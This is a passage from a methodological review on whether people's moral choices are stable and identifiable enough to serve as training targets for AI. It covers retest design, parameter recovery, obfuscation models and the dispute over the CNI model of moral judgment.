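and $c$ is 12.5%. The assumption about reversals within a session is a simplification, since someone may settle on a new rule halfway through 60 questions. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the method's assumptions, and found the analysis robust to certain violations. The kidney data include the repeats this method needs, but the response stability score pools those within a session and those between sessions.

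If people really change their minds, the changes should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), using six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They asked 288 people to judge the dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and 241 of them to judge a third time. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of people switched between "should" and "should not" from the first round to the second. Those who switched had about five times the odds of switching again in the third round. Less than a fifth of the switches came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind. This is decent evidence that reasoning isn't the main cause of the switches, at least over a week or two, though people are not always good at reporting why they changed an answer.

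The kidney study gives more support to simplification. Participants with high response stability relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and ignoring the other features, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers should prefer the early answers, when participants considered everything, if people were tired, but the later answers if they were learning. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

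They also report that the doubly unstable group kept changing how much importance it gave each feature, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and their measure of change. But the measure adds up the changes since the first session, so it can never fall, which makes the correlation weaker evidence of continued change than it seems.

Some people may change their answers because they have no preference. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without being inconsistent in their principles. Forcing a choice makes this indifference look like noise, and an "equally deserving" option would record it properly. If answers change because of slips, developers can keep them all and train on the proportion that favoured each patient. If they change because of a lasting change of mind, developers need recent answers and regular retraining, but must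 first decide whether the new view is a value or a mistake.

Developers also can't count on noise to average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's judgements. In one set, a person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, choosing whose answers to keep can change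 what the model learns.

A common remedy for unstable answers is to give more weight to participants whose answers are stable. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about robot behaviour, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and weights participants this way. It presents the weighting as a way to reduce noise while keeping real differences between people. In the kidney study, though, the less stable participants tended to be those who took more features into account, so weighting by stability there would shift the training data towards people with simple rules.

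Replacing people with simulations would hide how often people change their answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), participants repeated 53% of their choices in economic games after two weeks. Simulations of the same people, built from interviews, repeated 89% of their own choices.

### What to include in a retest

Before fitting a model, researchers need to repeat questions within each session to estimate how often people slip, and across sessions to detect whether they change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same one 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore left the slight preferences out of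 their tests, but with only one repeat after a delay, they could not tell whether people had slipped or changed their minds.

The repeats should include easy and hard questions. Changed answers to easy questions suggest that people weren't paying attention, while repeating hard ones shows how reliable the answers are where the weights matter most. Both kidney studies shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right. Otherwise, someone who always clicked on the left would seem to have a stable moral view. Repeats should be separated by other questions so that people are less likely to recognise them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also changed the characters' names between the first two rounds.

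Finally, some of the repeated questions should be a random sample of those used to test the model. Keswani and colleagues chose their six repeated pairs to cover a wide range of disagreement, but drew most of the other questions at random. The 80% to 94% stability on those six pairs is therefore not the upper limit on a model's accuracy for the rest of the questionnaire. If random pairs are mostly easy, people may answer them more consistently, and a model with 90% held-out accuracy could still be wrong about many answers that people would repeat.

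## Whether the parameters can be recovered from the choices

Even if people always gave the same answers, those answers might not determine the model's parameters. Several sets of parameter values can imply the same choices, in which case fitting the model yields only one of them.

A model lacks structural identifiability if different parameter values give exactly the same choice probabilities for every question in a study. Repeating those questions any number of times would not help. If the probabilities differ slightly, researchers could distinguish the values with a very large study, but the model lacks practical identifiability if they cannot do so with the actual study, which might have 60 questions per person.

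### Different values, same choices

The kidney model is structurally unidentifiable until someone fixes its scale, because the choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and each weight. Researchers usually set $\beta$ to 1, or set one weight to 1 and measure the others against it.

The harm-aversion model from the shock experiments has a subtler problem. In each trial, the more harmful option brings the participant more money and causes more shocks. Yu and colleagues give its value, relative to the less harmful option, as

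$$V = (1 - \kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is harm aversion, which runs from 0 to 1. The probability of choosing the harmful option is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta V})$. The weights on money and shocks add up to 1, which fixes the scale of $V$, so researchers can estimate both $\kappa$ and $\beta$ if they choose suitable trials.

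Suppose a study is badly designed, so that every trial offers exactly one extra unit of money per extra shock. Then $V = (1 - 2\kappa)\,\Delta m$, and the choices depend on $\beta$ and $\kappa$ only through the product $\beta(1 - 2\kappa)$. The first two rows of the table come from such a study, and the third is a new trial.

| Trial | Chance of harmful choice, $\kappa = 0.3$, $\beta = 1$ | Chance of harmful choice, $\kappa = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ |
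|---|---|---|
| $\Delta m = 1$, $\Delta s = 1$ | 60% | 60% |
| $\Delta m = 5$, $\Delta s = 5$ | 88% | 88% |
| $\Delta m = 1$, $\Delta s = 3$ | 45% | 57% |

One column describes someone who dislikes causing harm and chooses fairly consistently, and the other describes someone who minds harm less and chooses more erratically. We can't tell them apart using the study's trials or held-out trials of the same kind. But on the new trial, the first person usually refuses the money and the second usually takes it.

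Parameter recovery can matter even to someone who only wants predictions. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, distinguish between working out which values produced the data and drawing sensible conclusions from it, and they note that a wrong model can still predict behaviour usefully. If an AI system only ever faced trials with equal amounts of money and shocks, either column would do. But a training target must also cover trade-offs that weren't in the questionnaire, and for those the answer depends on which column is used.

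We could estimate $\kappa$ perfectly and still not know why people demand more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. They may find the stranger's pain worse than their own, or they may value money less when they earn it by hurting someone. Since $\kappa$ is an exchange rate, it rises in both cases. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that favoured the second explanation. The people with the largest gap between $\kappa$ for shocking others and $\kappa$ for shocking themselves had weaker brain responses to money gained by shocking others, but their responses to others' pain were not related to the gap. The two explanations make different predictions when no money is involved, for example if a person must decide who gets a shock.

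### Which questions settle the values

The formula is easier to use for planning a study after some rearranging. If $r$ is money's share of the total, $\Delta m / (\Delta m + \Delta s)$, then

$$V = (r - \kappa)(\Delta m + \Delta s)$$

A person is indifferent when $r = \kappa$. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* uses two simulated peers, a "prosocial" one with a $\kappa$ of 0.8 and an "antisocial" one with a $\kappa$ of 0.2. The prosocial peer is indifferent at four units of money per extra shock, and the antisocial peer at a quarter of a unit.

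In the flawed study $r$ is always 0.5, so the choices determine only the product $\beta(0.5 - \kappa)$. Adding trials with a second value of $r$ gives a second product, and the two together determine both parameters. Real studies use more than two values. For *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, researchers at Peking University listed 1,881 combinations of money and shocks and picked 60 trials whose values of $r$ were evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99.

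The two parameters are best estimated from different trials. For a given total of money and shocks, the best trials for estimating $\kappa$ are those at a person's indifference point, but these carry no information about $\beta$, because the person chooses each option half the time whatever $\beta$ is. The best trials for estimating $\beta$ are those in which the person picks the preferred option about 92% of the time. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* fitted each of 42 trials to the indifference point of a simulated agent. If the agents differ enough, a real participant finds a few of these trials difficult and most fairly easy, which is about right for estimating both parameters.

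The same choices can give a much more precise estimate of one parameter than of the other. As a rough example, suppose a person with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ answers 60 trials, with $r$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\Delta m + \Delta s$ always equal to 10. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 for $\kappa$ and 0.24 for $\beta$, so the study would measure this person's harm aversion well but their consistency poorly. With only 15 trials, both standard errors would double.

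Good questions don't help with people who always answer the same way. If someone refuses every offer, $\kappa$ could be anything above the highest ratio in the study, and the data put no upper limit on $\beta$. The oxytocin researchers excluded two people who always chose the same option. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which participants could lie about a die roll for money. They excluded three people from their modelling for always cheating or always being honest in the first 50 trials. Excluding such people is a sensible way to protect the estimates, but a model meant to represent what people value would then omit those who won't cheat for any amount on offer.

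### Practising on simulated people

Most models are too complicated for such calculations, so researchers use parameter recovery to check whether fitting a model returns the true parameter values. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, describe the basic steps as simulating choices with known parameter values, fitting the same model to them, and correlating the fitted values with the true ones.

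The simulated people should answer the questions in the real study, and the same number of them. Their parameter values should cover the range that is plausible for real participants, because some values are easier to recover than others, as Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma point out in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*. The researchers should then plot the true values against the estimates. A correlation alone can mislead, since estimates exactly double the true values would correlate perfectly with them. Finally, the researchers should simulate the same person many times and check whether errors in one parameter are correlated with errors in another.

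The parameters of some moral models can be recovered very well from simulated choices. *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* models how much money people return to someone who has entrusted it to them. The researchers simulated 57 participants and found correlations of 1.00 and 0.93 between the true and recovered values of the model's two parameters. But they drew the true values at random from the whole parameter space, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get. If real participants' values were closer together, errors of the same size could put the participants in the wrong order.

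Some parameters in a model can also be recovered much better than others. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, the correlations between the true and estimated values of three scaling parameters were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04, so the third estimate gave almost no information about the simulated person.

Poor recovery usually occurs because a change in one parameter can largely cancel out a change in another. Such models are called sloppy. Their parameters are identifiable in principle, but many combinations fit the data almost equally well. Spektor and Kellen describe a case from a gambling task in which two sets of values fitted one participant equally well. One set implied that the participant had a good memory and chose consistently, and the other that the participant had a poor memory, chose inconsistently and cared more about losses than wins.

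### The same person, different questions

Whether parameters can be recovered depends on the questionnaire as much as on the model. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* tested 11 models of how people choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The researchers simulated 330,000 sets of answers to three existing questionnaires. For the two simplest models that value each payment by its delay, the correlations between true and recovered values were between 0.33 and 0.51 with a widely used set of 27 questions, and between 0.85 and 0.98 with 380 questions that combined 20 amounts with 19 delays.

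The third questionnaire was nearly as long, with 300 questions, but recovery was worse than with the 380-question one, and the correlation was sometimes negative. Its designers tailored the questions to each participant to bring out three known effects, with 100 questions for each. On two of these sets, most participants chose the same option at least 85% of the time, so their answers gave little information about the parameters.

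The researchers also used this questionnaire to estimate each participant's parameters three times, once from each set of 100 questions. If a parameter measures something stable about a person, the three estimates should agree. Of the 37 parameters in the 11 models, only five, seven or nine showed a credible correlation, depending on which two sets the researchers compared. Only two parameters, both measuring a bias towards the sooner payment, agreed across all three sets.

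The researchers point out that estimates of parameters this hard to recover would differ even if the people had not changed, so the differences don't show that people lack a stable attitude to waiting. Similarly, before testing whether a moral weight stays the same from one kind of dilemma to another, researchers have to show that each set of questions can measure it.

The study also shows a risk in choosing models by their fit. The best-scoring model overall had at least one parameter whose correlation was below 0.1, even with the 380 questions. That model came first on two questionnaires and close to the top on the other.

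### People who hide what they value

Parameter recovery assumes that the model is true, because the simulated people decide exactly as the model describes. A model can therefore pass the test and still return the wrong values for real people.

*Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models* (Szép, 2022) points out that people may deliberately choose options that hide what they value, which is particularly relevant to moral questions. In one example, a politician must cut one of three welfare programmes. Two clearly help a particular group, people on the minimum wage or pensioners, but it isn't obvious whom the third helps. Cutting the third reveals the least about the politician's priorities.

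The obfuscation model, which Chorus and colleagues developed and Szép extended, describes this as a trade-off. The decision-maker imagines an onlooker who starts with a list of possible weights $w$, all equally probable, and updates those probabilities after seeing option $j$ chosen. The onlooker's remaining uncertainty is the entropy

$$H_j = -\sum_w P(w \mid j) \ln P(w \mid j)$$

$H_j$ is highest when the choice leaves all the weights equally probable. The decision-maker multiplies $H_j$ by a parameter for the desire to hide and adds the result to the ordinary value of the option.

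Szép simulated 500 people who each made 15 choices among three options. Each option had two features, with true weights of 1 and 2. Some people hid each choice separately, while others took into account what their earlier choices had revealed. The table shows how the results changed as the desire to hide grew.

| | Each choice hidden separately | Earlier choices taken into account |
|---|---|---|
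| Analyst ignores hiding | Weights more biased, standard errors larger | Weights more biased, standard errors smaller |
| Analyst models hiding correctly | Weights unbiased, standard errors larger | Weights unbiased, standard errors larger |

An analyst who models the hiding correctly can therefore recover the weights with only some loss of precision. But the analyst in the simulation knew which weights the imagined onlooker considered possible and how the onlooker would update. Nobody running a real survey would have that information, and Szép notes that the assumption is restrictive.

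The top right cell is the most worrying. The analyst gets the wrong weights and also becomes more confident in them, and asking each person more questions makes both problems worse. A recovery test would not have caught this, because when nobody hid anything, the analyst who ignored hiding recovered the true weights without trouble. (Szép had similar difficulty with Decision Field Theory, a model of how people deliberate, whose psychological parameters could not be recovered without bias from choices alone.)

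Chorus and colleagues found that people in a laboratory would make choices that hid their values when given an incentive, but this doesn't show how often people do so in moral surveys. An anonymous visitor to a website has less reason to, although someone asked whether drinking should count against a patient might still prefer an answer that doesn't look harsh.

### Comparing one person with another

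Fixing a scale is harmless when the model describes one person. It can mislead researchers when they compare people, because it treats the fixed parameter as equal for everyone when it may not be. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, simulated 20 people trying to detect a faint signal, who differed systematically in how much evidence they required before reporting one. With the usual scale, the analysis found this difference. When the researchers fixed a different parameter, the same data seemed to show that people differed mainly in how noisy their perception was.

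The harm-aversion model has the same weakness. Suppose one pound adds 0.7 to an option's value for Anna and one shock subtracts 0.3, while for Ben the figures are 0.2 and 0.6 (both with $\beta$ already multiplied in). Since $\beta$ is the sum of the two weights and $\kappa$ is the share that belongs to shocks, the unit of money affects both:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, money in pounds | 1.00 | 0.80 |
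| $\beta$, money in ten-pence coins | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| $\kappa$, money in pounds | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| $\kappa$, money in ten-pence coins | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Price of one shock | £0.43 | £3.00 |

Anna is more consistent than Ben if the researcher counts money in pounds, but less consistent if the researcher counts it in coins, even though each of them makes the same choices in both cases. Only the price of a shock, $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ converted into money, stays the same.

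This affects training targets that combine people's weights. Suppose two people disagree equally strongly about whether a kidney patient's past crimes should matter, but one answers three times as consistently. If $\beta$ is set to 1 for both, the consistent person's fitted weight will be three times as large, so the average will favor that person's view. A system that averages fitted weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues' did, therefore gives consistent people more influence unless someone rescales the weights first. Giving them more influence may be justified, but it should be a deliberate decision. A low $\beta$ also doesn't show that someone is making mistakes, because researchers cannot separate people's values from their errors using choices alone.

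### Remedies and what they cost

Collecting more data improves the parameter estimates of a sloppy model only slowly. Spektor and Kellen simulated people learning by trial and error which of two options paid off more often. With 100 trials per person, the 95% interval for choice consistency covered 67% of the range the researchers allowed. Doubling the number of trials reduced this to 58%, and even 2,000 trials left it at 33%. Revealing what the other option would have paid helped about as much as doubling the trials. But people may behave differently when they know what they missed, so the estimates may not describe how they choose without that information.

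Another approach is to use an empirical prior, which treats parameter values that were common in earlier studies as more probable in the new one. Spektor and Kellen found that this didn't reliably improve recovery. They also tested it on a model of people accepting or rejecting 64 gambles. Even when the simulated people came from exactly the population that the prior described, the 95% intervals contained the true values only 57% to 66% of the time. When the prior came from a different version of the experiment, that rate fell to 31% for the loss aversion parameter.

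The first of those results is odd, because if the true values come from the prior and the intervals are calculated exactly, 95% intervals must contain the true value 95% of the time on average, however sloppy the model is. The shortfall probably arose because the algorithm explored only some of the many parameter combinations that fitted the data almost equally well. The practical warning still holds, because the results looked normal and an analyst with real data would have had no reason to doubt them.

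Hierarchical estimation, which Kim and colleagues used on the Moral Machine data, estimates each person's parameters partly from the answers of other people in the same study. Spektor and Kellen consider it most useful when the questions are good and the model is identifiable, but each person has given too few answers. However, it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average. Suppose someone's own answers suggest a $\kappa$ of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2, and the group has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is 0.5. This reduces the average error across the group, but it makes a person with a rare and sincere conviction look much like everyone else.

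Response times can help because people tend to choose slowly when the options are close in value, so the same choice carries different information depending on how quickly it was made. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* fitted a model of both choices and response times to moral decisions and recovered its three parameters with correlations between 0.83 and 0.99. Such models need further assumptions about how people reach a decision. They also suit short, uniform trials better than written dilemmas, where people spend much of the time reading.

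Careless answers need a different remedy. Guo and colleagues replaced up to 25% of simulated choices with random ones and found that even a small proportion badly impaired recovery, especially of choice consistency. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises giving a low probability to a choice the person made, so a few slips on easy questions can outweigh many sensible answers. Suppose someone with $\beta = 1$ answers at random 5% of the time. The fitted $\beta$ would be about 0.94 on questions where one option leads by 1 point, and about 0.60 on easier questions where it leads by 6 points.

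Guo and colleagues recommend fitting methods that limit the penalty for any one answer, and these methods recovered the parameters much better. Researchers can instead add a parameter for the share of random answers. Both approaches treat surprising answers as noise, which is risky in moral research because those answers may follow a rule that the model lacks. For example, a participant might trade money against shocks in the usual way but refuse any offer involving more than 15 shocks. Researchers should look at the answers such a method discounts before accepting its estimates.

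The easiest remedy is to report only what the choices can determine. Van Maanen and Miletić suggest stating the units of each parameter, as people do when they give a car's fuel consumption in litres per kilometre. For the shock experiments, researchers would report a price per shock in pounds rather than $\kappa$ alone. For the person who refused every offer, they would report only that the price is higher than the best offer in the study.

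## Whether a parameter means the same thing in every condition: the CNI model

Even a parameter that researchers can recover from simulated choices may not describe the same thing in every situation. Suppose a model uses one number for how much a person's answers follow moral norms, both when a norm forbids killing and when a norm calls for stopping a killer. The model then assumes invariance, meaning that the number is the same in both conditions. If the true values differ, the estimate is a blend that may be wrong for both. The CNI model is a useful case because psychologists have applied it widely, its equations are short, and its critics and defenders have debated this assumption in detail.

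### What a trolley dilemma cannot separate

In a trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Psychologists usually call acting the utilitarian answer, because it gives the better total outcome, and call refusing to act the deontological answer, because it respects a rule against killing. But someone may instead refuse because they prefer to do nothing in any difficult situation, or act because killing doesn't trouble them much.

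Conway and Gawronski addressed part of this problem in 2013 with process dissociation, which compares cases where two influences on an answer conflict with cases where they agree. They added dilemmas in which the harmful act brings too little benefit to justify it. A person who would kill in those dilemmas too isn't weighing the consequences. But the norm forbade action in every dilemma, so respect for the norm could not be distinguished from a preference for inaction. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues added dilemmas in which the norm requires action, usually to stop somebody else from causing harm.

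In one scenario, a surgeon could end a comatose patient's life support and give the organs to five accident victims. Depending on the version, the five will either die without the organs or have serious health problems for life. In two other versions, a colleague plans to take the organs, and the surgeon could prevent it by telling the hospital's director.

In the CNI model's processing tree, an answer follows the consequences with probability $C$. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability $N$. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability $I$ and action with probability $1 - I$. The last column of the table uses the made-up values $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.4$ and $I = 0.6$.

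| Possible action | Without the organs, the five will | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the organs | die | not acting | acting | $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 47% |
| Take the organs | have health problems | not acting | not acting | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 17% |
| Stop the colleague | have health problems | acting | acting | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 75% |
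| Stop the colleague | die | acting | not acting | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 45% |

In the third row, for example, the consequences lead to action 30% of the time, the norm adds $0.7 \times 0.4$, or 28%, and the last branch adds $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or about 17%.

Researchers calculate the parameters from the action rates. The first two rows differ by 30 points, as do the last two, so $C = 0.3$. The third row and the first differ by 28 points, which equals $(1-C)N$, so $N = 0.28/0.7 = 0.4$.

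These calculations assume that $C$ is the same in all four kinds of dilemma, whether the benefit is five lives or relief from health problems. They also assume that $N$ is the same for the rule against killing a patient and the duty to stop a colleague from killing one.

### Whether participants read the dilemmas as intended

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) argues that the two norms are unlikely to be equally strong. Most people consider killing a patient worse than failing to stop someone else from doing it. Overruling a colleague can also have consequences of its own, such as hurt feelings, retaliation or weakened lines of authority. The colleague may also know something the participant doesn't.

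Baron and Goodwin also found many of the scenarios ambiguous. In one, a president decides whether to pay guerrillas a ransom to save a journalist from beheading. The CNI researchers assumed a norm in favour of paying, but not giving in to kidnappers is also a familiar norm.

In one of the original studies, 29% of answers approved of an act that the norm and the consequences were both supposed to oppose, and 32% rejected an act that both were supposed to favour. Baron and Goodwin call such answers "perverse". They suspected that many of these participants had understood the dilemmas differently from the researchers, so they ran two experiments with 100 people each, in which participants also said which option had the better outcome and which a moral rule favoured. In two of the original scenarios, 26% to 40% of answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% by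 the participants' own.

Those lower figures probably exaggerate the misunderstanding. Participants classified each dilemma after choosing, and they tended to say that norms and consequences favored the same choice even in dilemmas designed to make them conflict. This suggests that some participants adjusted their classifications to match their choices. Others were careless, since people who answered faster in the second experiment gave many more perverse answers by the researchers' classification (a correlation of −0.63 with response time).

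The model nevertheless depends on such answers. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, give the example of a health provider that can offer everyone a cancer test that saves 1,000 lives, or offer a randomly chosen half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. If the two numbers are swapped, equal treatment also saves more lives, and almost nobody would choose the other option. If people split evenly when equality and lives conflict, and never give perverse answers, the equations give $C = 0.5$ and $N = 1$. The data contain no information about $I$, because nobody reaches the last branch.

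When perverse answers do occur, their cause affects what the parameters mean. The next table comes from Baron and Goodwin's worked example and lists the action rates in the same order as the four rows above.

| Situation | Action rates | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms equally strong, consequences clear | 50%, 10%, 90%, 50% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Benefits of acting are ambiguous | 30%, 10%, 70%, 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
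| Call to intervene is weaker | 50%, 10%, 70%, 30% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row, the only change is a weaker norm in the two dilemmas about intervening. But $I$ rises from 0.50 to 0.75, as if people had become more reluctant to act in general.

The model fits all three rows perfectly. In its equations, the first action rate minus the second equals $C$, and so does the third minus the fourth. With four rates and three parameters, the only testable prediction is that these two differences are equal. Both still equal $C$ when prohibitions and interventions have different values of $N$, so the model still fits perfectly. A study of this design therefore cannot detect unequal values of $N$ from the model's fit to the average action rates, however many people take part.

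This weakens the main reply from Gawronski and colleagues, who pointed out later in 2020 that the model had fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. A good fit is some evidence that $C$ is constant, but not that $N$ is. They also noted that $N$ was above zero in nearly every sample, as expected if people answer as though they accept the researchers' classification. Baron and Goodwin consider this test too weak, because $N$ can be above zero even when a large minority reads the dilemmas differently.

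Gawronski and colleagues also replied that the model describes patterns of answers, not the thoughts behind them, so participants' own views about the relevant norm cannot show that it is invalid. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a tool for describing answers, but it is less helpful if $C$ and $N$ are meant to measure what people value.

Both sides conceded some points. Gawronski and colleagues agreed that putting $C$ before $N$ in the tree is arbitrary and that a general preference for inaction can itself be deontological. They also agreed that the ransom scenario had failed, because changing the norm made no difference to people's answers in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They advised researchers to drop the scenario, although their findings barely changed without it. Baron and Goodwin accepted that the model usually fits well,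 that new analyses of individual scenarios had resolved much of their complaint about inconsistency, and that researchers may reasonably define deontology to exclude a bias towards inaction. They still denied that the researchers' intentions determine what a dilemma means.

The dispute affects one of the model's best-known results. In older studies, people who scored high on psychopathy gave more utilitarian answers, which is puzzling if those answers show concern for the greater good. Studies with the CNI model found that such people had lower values of $C$, $N$ and $I$, which seemed to solve the puzzle. But when Baron and Goodwin reanalysed one of these studies, they found that the highest scorers hardly distinguished between dilemmas where everything favoured acting and dilemmas where everything opposed it. These participants may have cared about neither norms nor consequences, or they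 may have read carelessly or understood the dilemmas differently, any of which would lower $C$ and $N$.

### Freeing the parameters with a skip option

Testing for invariance requires a separate $C$ for each of the four kinds of dilemma and a separate $N$ for each of the two kinds of norm. With $I$, that makes seven parameters, but a standard CNI study provides only four action rates, too few to estimate all seven. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, obtained more rates by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. Each kind of dilemma then provides two independent rates, one for acting and one for skipping, or eight in total.

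In the extended model, called CNIS, people skip only when neither consequences nor norms have settled the answer. They then do so with probability $S$:

$$P(\text{skip}) = (1 - C_j)(1 - N_k)\,S$$

Here $j$ stands for the kind of dilemma and $k$ for the kind of norm. If people skip one kind of dilemma less often than another, and $S$ is the same for both, $C$ or $N$ must differ between them. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer compared an eight-parameter version (four values of $C$, two of $N$, one $I$ and one $S$) with a four-parameter version that kept $C$ and $N$ constant.

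In the study, 486 people each judged 40 dilemmas, consisting of ten scenarios in four versions. The eight-parameter version of the model predicted better. Its expected log predictive density, which estimates how well a model would predict new answers, was higher by 79.6 (standard error 14.8).

$N$ was 0.16 higher for interventions than for prohibitions, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.27. Baron and Goodwin were right to doubt that $N$ was constant, but their argument suggested that it would be lower for interventions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer speculate that people who are asked whether to veto a plan take the question as a hint that something is wrong with the plan.

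$C$ also varied. It was close to zero when the norm required a veto but the consequences were better without one, and it was 0.10 to 0.14 higher in the other three conditions. To follow the consequences in the near-zero condition, participants had to answer that a veto was unacceptable, and the researchers suspect that this double negative discouraged them from doing so.

The paper's printed example, about infecting 100 people to make a vaccine, contains a discrepancy. The vaccine saves 500 lives in the version where the consequences should favour a veto, but only 100 in the version where they should oppose one. The two column headings may simply be swapped, but if the researchers coded the data the same way, their estimates for interventions would be unreliable.

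Neither version passed the posterior predictive checks, although the eight-parameter version came closer. Its predictions did not match the average response rates or how much people differed. A model with as many parameters as there are average rates should usually come close to matching them, so parts of the tree may be wrong.

The eight-parameter version also makes an invariance assumption, since it uses one $S$ for every kind of dilemma. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer examined $S$ in a second experiment with 1,040 people. They told about half the participants that people typically skip at most 10% of dilemmas, and told the rest that people skip at least 25%. The first group skipped 3.9% of dilemmas and the second skipped 12.8%, and $S$ was the only parameter that clearly differed between them. This supports their interpretation of $S$, but doesn't show that $S$ is the same for every kind of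 dilemma.

They therefore fitted a rival version with four values of $S$ but only one $C$ and one $N$. It predicted worse than the eight-parameter version, by 87.5 (standard error 17.5) in the group that skipped more and by 30.3 (standard error 13.4) in the group that skipped less. The second difference is just over two standard errors. No version could let $C$, $N$ and $S$ all vary, because that would take 11 parameters and the data contain only eight rates.

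Most worryingly, a researcher who validated the four-parameter version by comparing it with earlier findings would have approved it. In the first experiment, its estimates of $C$ and $N$ were above zero and its estimate of $I$ showed a bias towards inaction, as in earlier studies. Psychopathy correlated at −0.44 with $C$, −0.67 with $N$ and −0.70 with $I$, and men had slightly lower values of $N$ and $I$ than women.

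Such agreement is weak evidence here, partly because the earlier CNI findings came from a model with the same assumption. Correlations can also hide errors, as they can in parameter recovery. The correlation with psychopathy wouldn't change if the model shifted everyone's estimated $N$ by the same amount. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer say that the two versions led to much the same conclusions in these data. They add that the conclusions could differ in other data, and that researchers cannot tell without fitting the extended version.

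### When people feel torn

In the original model, the norm has no influence on an answer once the consequences have settled it. The chance that neither settles it is $(1-C)(1-N)$, whether the two conflict or agree. The model therefore cannot represent somebody who feels drawn to both at once.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, published in April, add a path for such people. In dilemmas where norms and consequences conflict, a person notices the conflict with probability $Con$ and resolves it with probability $Res$. A person who resolves it sides with the consequences with probability

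$$\frac{C}{C + N}$$

and otherwise with the norm. With $C = 0.3$ and $N = 0.4$, that person follows the consequences 43% of the time. A person who notices the conflict but cannot resolve it skips the dilemma. If the person doesn't notice a conflict, or there isn't one, the answer follows the paths of the CNIS model.

The researchers also rewrote the scenarios to meet some of Baron and Goodwin's objections. In the versions that call for intervention, an assistant has selected the harmful action in the belief that the participant wants it, so reversing it no longer means defying a colleague or a superior. In the dilemmas with lives on both sides, the choice is always between one life and five.

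In the first of three experiments, 787 people completed two sessions a week apart, and the researchers analysed the 769 who identified as male or female. In one session, the victim's death was presented as the means of saving the five, and in the other as a side effect. The conflict model predicted better than the CNIS versions, and only models with the conflict path matched the average response rates. $C$ and $N$ again varied with the kind of dilemma.

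The parameters also varied with the victim's role. $N$ was generally higher and $C$ lower when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. Participants had also judged arguments between fictional participants, and only about 10% took a side that treats means and side effects differently. But the parameters also shifted among the remaining participants. The wording could explain part of the shift, because the victim "will die" in one version and "will highly likely die" in the other.

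The second, preregistered experiment used 1,013 participants to test what the new parameters measure. Encouraging people to skip lowered $Res$, as the researchers predicted, but also changed $S$ slightly. $Con$ was higher for people who said they felt more torn in the dilemmas designed as conflicts than in the others. This correlation was 0.34 among people encouraged to skip and 0.13 among those discouraged from skipping, so $Con$ is at best a rough measure of how conflicted somebody feels.

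On average, people felt about two points more torn on a seven-point scale when norms and consequences were supposed to conflict. This suggests that the labels in these studies were correct, so a possible labelling mistake in the earlier paper matters less to the general finding that the parameters vary.

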